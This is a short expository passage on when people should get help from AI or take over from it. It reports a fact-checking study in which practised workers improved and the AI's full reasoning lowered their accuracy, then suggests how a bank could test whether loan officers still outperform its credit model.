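People can improve as well. In a later round of the fact-checking study, workers from the same pool had more practice, and their average unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Deferral to these workers without any AI help was 90.3 per cent accurate. Showing them the AI's evidence had helped before but no longer made a significant difference, and showing them its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as people gain experience.

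Neither study followed the same people and tasks through several generations of AI, so it is unknown how fast people's advantage shrinks. A bank could measure this by asking officers to judge some of the applications the model passes to them before they see its estimate, then comparing the officers' judgments and the model's estimates with how the granted loans turned out. Even if the officers were no longer more accurate than the model on those applications, the bank would still have a reason to send them cases where a phone call or a visit might uncover information the model didn't have.
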